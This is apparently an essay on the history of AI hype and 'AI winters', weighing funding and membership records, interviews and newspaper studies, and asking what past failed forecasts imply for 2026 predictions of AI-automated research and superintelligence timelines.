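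In the United States, researchers worried in 1973 that officials would use Lighthill's report as an excuse to end their funding. Allen Hammond reported in *Science* that the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), was spending about $4.5 million a year on AI, and the National Science Foundation another $1.5 million. Researchers told him that ARPA was getting nervous about basic research. He also wrote that the field had outgrown its optimism but that people still judged it by its early promises, which many researchers thought unfair. The memory of broken promises was therefore already a burden to the field before the first AI winter is supposed to have begun.

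Haigh argues that this winter never happened. The ACM's AI group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years, it had 3,500. It had grown by about 23% a year since 1973, slightly faster than before, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In Google's database of English-language books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common during the 1970s, after its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

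Haigh suggests that the story of an AI winter spread because the people hurt most by the slowdown were also well placed to tell it. In the 1960s ARPA gave large sums to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or specific deliverables. Any slowdown hurt these laboratories most, and their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, identifies seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. A lecturer who started teaching AI at a less famous university in 1975 experienced the decade very differently but was much less likely to publish an account of it.

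This explanation is plausible, but membership doesn't measure funding. ACM members could join the AI group for $3 a year, so many of the new members may have been curious programmers with no research funding to lose. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered ARPA cutting some groups' two-million-dollar annual contracts "to almost nothing". Two contracts of that size would have used up most of the $4.5 million that Hammond reported. Unless that figure left out a large part of ARPA's spending, Moravec can only have been describing one or two groups, though the cuts would have been disastrous for them.

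Other evidence on funding is mixed. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", but the agency began to demand interim reports and more tangible results. SRI, where Shakey was built, suffered when ARPA moved money out of robotics after Lighthill's report and a similar American review. ARPA had also committed $3 million a year to speech recognition from 1971, but it ended that programme after five years without the planned follow-on project. Much of the tightening had started before Lighthill's report. The council traces it to a new director and a 1969 law restricting the Defense Department to research of direct military use.

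If the council is right about the three universities, their researchers lost mainly freedom, and much less money than the word "winter" implies. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford described the change as the "end of Eden". But the council relied mostly on published histories and interviews with leaders of AI centres, and made little use of the agencies' files. Its account of the money therefore depends partly on AI researchers' memories. A year-by-year list of ARPA's payments to each laboratory would settle the matter, but neither Haigh nor the council provides one.

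Historians of AI do not agree on the dates either. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig place the field's "dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, called the period from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", which overlaps with most of the period Wikipedia gives for the first AI winter. The evidence fits a decade in which AI grew as a discipline while its largest British laboratory and some American projects lost support.

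### The slump after expert systems

Haigh accepts that AI had a real winter, but places it after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn of a coming collapse. People applied it to the 1970s only later.

Muehlhauser found that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s mostly concerned narrow programs with commercial uses, rather than human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The disappointment that followed the boom is therefore weak evidence about how well experts predict human-level AI.

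Expert systems failed commercially because companies bought them to save on scarce experts and then had to hire other experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation, the industry's showcase customer, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, an expense few other firms could afford.

Several records show the slump. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Yet Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established staff left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

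1987 looks too early as the starting date for a decline in public funding. The National Research Council gives total US federal spending on AI research, including a large military programme called Strategic Computing, as $106 million in 1984, $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. Annual US AI-related patents also grew, from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain part of the increase. The downturn affected investors and conference organisers well before it affected federal agencies, and some companies were putting AI into larger products throughout.

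Brown and Michael's interviews could not have revealed differences like these. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, remembered "explosive growth" there, while Moravec remembered contracts cut to almost nothing at about the same time. Both may have accurately described what they saw. A sociologist who interviewed both men would still need membership lists and accounts to learn whose experience was typical.

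## How memories of past AI hype are used to argue about AI's future

Some AI researchers predicted a slump while the expert-systems boom was still growing. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" discussed the danger that expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, described a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. The slump began at least two years later.

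Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the argument from memory more fully in *AI: great expectations* (1988), a column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*. Factory robots had proved useful, but less useful than start-ups had promised six or eight years earlier. Expert systems were now disappointing too, and investors were moving on to neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Brooks pointed out that neural networks had already had one boom in the early 1960s, and that the old-timers, "immunized" by it, were less excited than the new converts.

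As evidence, Brooks recalled a Stanford professor predicting in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. Brooks republished the column in 2025 as a comment on excitement about generative AI and humanoid robots. This time he looked up the professor's paper, and he admitted "overstating the things that I said he was overstating". The professor, Bernard Widrow, had proposed a computer that people would teach in "the language of men", and planned to connect about 30 artificial neurons to an IBM machine within a year. The passage Brooks quotes does not mention English or give a date for the end of programming.

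Brooks still thinks Widrow's claims were overblown, because fulfilling them took decades of research and more than a billion times as many connections. But language models do now write programs from instructions in English. Remembering the 1960s was useful to someone deciding in 1988 whether to back a neural-network start-up. It would have misled anyone who concluded from it that neural networks would never achieve much, though Brooks did not claim this.

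### What British researchers remembered and expected

Galanos's 2023 Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly from 2017 to 2019. Fourteen of them, under joking pseudonyms, discuss hype and AI winters. For this part, Galanos mainly chose people with at least 20 years' experience, so they remember more of AI's past than most people in the field.

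Matt McMeister took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s and stayed on as a research assistant, but learned only from talking to Galanos that this had been the middle of an AI winter. Evan Replicautious remembered a period of low enthusiasm for AI that the usual histories leave out. In 2007 and 2008, it was very hard to interest rich European and Californian investors in a fund run by AI.

Theodore Prover described how the memory of failure changed what people did. In the 1980s the Alvey programme, a British government computing initiative, paid for much AI research but called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems", because AI still had a bad name after Lighthill's report. Researchers hated the label, "but we still took the money". This is better evidence of performativity than Brown and Michael had for their speakers' views on stem cells, since it concerns a real funding programme,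 but it is still one person's recollection some thirty years later.

Aaron Auticous, who worked in AI during the Alvey years, thought it unfair to treat the founders' forecasts as predictions. Auticous called them "motivational statements", meant to make people want to take part, and said they lose their force if the speaker qualifies them. They therefore work best when listeners take them as predictions, and an official who funds research because of them has still received bad information.

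The people who award funding can also push researchers to exaggerate. Dalia Virtualia told Galanos about a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues warned the psychologist not to promise speech recognition, which did not yet work on children's voices. But the social scientists reviewing the project in an internal competition would not approve it without speech recognition.

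Several speakers discussed whether another AI winter was coming. Edmond Intelligendson said that people in almost every industry were "almost betting on" AI to solve their problems, and might turn to quantum computing or nuclear fusion when it failed them. Auticous expected "a slowing down, but not a sharp cold winter", because driverless cars were late and deep learning systems (many-layered neural networks) were often biased, fragile and opaque. Ravi Autonomaskar disliked the wild promises but thought the engineering might prove useful enough for people to forget them.

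Their expectations are now past futures too. Autonomaskar's expectation has proved largely accurate, and Auticous's was reasonably accurate for the next few years, when press interest in AI declined. The AI winter Intelligendson feared has not happened, but Intelligendson gave no date, so the fear could still prove correct. None of the three foresaw the boom in language models that began in late 2022.

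### Newspapers before ChatGPT

People often remember the years before ChatGPT as a time of constant hype about AI. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) checked this memory against 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for the benefits and drawbacks it mentioned, the people it cited and the language it used. Vicsek and colleagues define hype as extravagantly positive language combined with rising coverage.

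The number of newspaper articles about AI peaked in 2019 and did not surge again until 2023. Most articles contained no extravagant language, and statements that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand claims about it. Coverage was still fairly positive: 46% of articles presented AI's benefits as outweighing its drawbacks, while 37% presented the reverse. The balance depended heavily on whom the journalist cited.

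| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Developers and vendors may have persuaded reporters to take a favourable view. But the subject of an article also affects whom a reporter calls, since reporters need to talk to the maker for a story about a new product and to critics for one about police surveillance.

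Some of the articles used the past as a warning. One in the *Wall Street Journal* compared current hype to the hype that led to earlier AI winters, and the *New York Times* called IBM's Watson system "a sobering example" of hubris. In 2022 the *Journal* reported that researchers thought it was time to reset expectations. ChatGPT's success within months does not prove those researchers wrong, because they were mostly objecting to exaggerated claims about existing systems, but it would have badly surprised a reader who took the tone of these articles as a forecast. The study covers a single year, during a dip in coverage, so it cannot show whether newspapers are exaggerating now.

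### Counting failed forecasts

People now draw three conclusions from the history of AI forecasting. Some discount current forecasts because AI has disappointed before. Others reply that today's AI differs from earlier AI in an important way. A third group holds that recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, so predicted dates should be earlier. Readers can judge each argument better by asking which past cases it relies on, how many there are, and whether the cause of the old errors still applies.

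The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects failed forecasts that people can cite to discount new ones. It includes Herbert Simon's forecasts and a statement that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky, who denied making it. The collection can't show how often forecasts fail, because it leaves out the correct ones.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records successes as well. By mid-August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most.

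Virtualia's story and JJC's remark that "the pressure is to hype" both suggest that funders still encourage exaggeration by rewarding large promises, which is a good reason to discount what applicants and company founders say. The technical causes of exaggeration have changed more. Expert systems broke down in situations their rules did not cover, whereas neural networks learn from data. Neural networks have weaknesses of their own, but the failure of expert systems is weak evidence of how serious those are.

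### The claim that this time differs

At conferences, Galanos heard optimists say "this time, we can do it" and sceptics say that history repeats itself. Both assumed that AI's history runs in cycles. Galanos suggests that AI may have changed too much for that assumption to hold, and that judging it by its past could be like judging chemistry by the failures of alchemy. But the promoters of any new technology can call its predecessor alchemy, so they need to say what has changed and why it matters.

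The difference forecasters now cite most is that AI does a growing share of AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI argues that copies of such systems could add the equivalent of millions of researchers and compress years of progress into months.

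METR, the testing organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

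Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

These are measurements, which RQL did not have when arguing that stem cells were unlike pig organs. But no past cases support the argument, because AI did no significant share of the research in earlier booms. Isaac Cognispatious, a retired researcher whom Galanos interviewed, recalled that the founders missed their predicted dates because each problem proved harder once they tried to build a solution. The parts of AI research that AI does not yet do could also prove harder than expected, and METR would not have measured that difficulty.

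### Shortening forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. This helps to explain why Todd and AI Forecast Ledger reach such different verdicts, since the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd considers it nearly right.

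The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has graded its own predictions. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates all coding by the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. The scenario's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the actual best was 74.5%. Across all the numerical forecasts, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

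Lifland and Kokotajlo could then lengthen the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace. The scenario had placed automated coding 21 months after publication and superintelligence 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, newer data had raised the pace to about 75%. Dividing the original timelines by that figure, without allowing for the slowdown, would give August 2027 for automated coding and the end of 2028 for superintelligence.

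How accurate the group was depends partly on which of its forecasts one checks. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on its published graph, which contained an error.

Journalists, meanwhile, were remembering the scenario as a firm prediction for 2027. The group complained about this in a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, saying it had never been confident of that date. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, as saying "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The change resembles Brooks's turning of Widrow's plan into a dated prophecy, but it took about a year rather than 26.

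The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress from the start, notes that the group drifted towards that view during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, hardly changed the dates.

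METR's report then led to the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect that during 2027 a company would choose AI researchers over the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

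Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030. These revisions are not all separate evidence, because METR's report was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project and Patel relies on it too.

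Todd's cases overlap in a similar way. The forecasts all concern the same 18 months, so one unexpected burst of progress would make most of them too slow, however many Todd includes. A different starting date can reverse the conclusion. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that progress on METR's coding tasks had been about 50% faster than the historical rate but slower than the leap Greenblatt had thought plausible for that year.

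Moving a forecast date closer makes sense only if the forecast still contains the error that made earlier ones too slow. Lifland and colleagues have already adjusted their forecast for METR's findings, so shortening it again because "forecasts have been too slow" counts the same evidence twice. But they could not establish why their model had failed, so it is unclear whether they have corrected the fault. They also rely on an estimate of AI's contribution to software research, which is very hard to measure. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that contribution to be behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025.

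The November forecast is also performative, and the forecasters hope to prevent what it describes. They call for an industry-wide pause, and their dates assume no major deliberate slowdown. If companies do pause, the absence of automated researchers at the end of 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions might still list it.

### Technical progress and investors' returns

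All three arguments concern what AI will be able to do, not how much money it will make. *AI 2027* shows that a forecast can overestimate the first without overestimating the second. In the scenario's first year, software test scores lagged behind its predictions, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in about October 2025, later than the scenario's date of June.

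Investors could lose money even if the technical forecasts are right, for instance if competition forces AI companies to pass most of the gains on to their customers. Expert systems often worked as their makers said they would, but many firms found them too expensive to maintain. A fall in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast of automated researchers in 2027.
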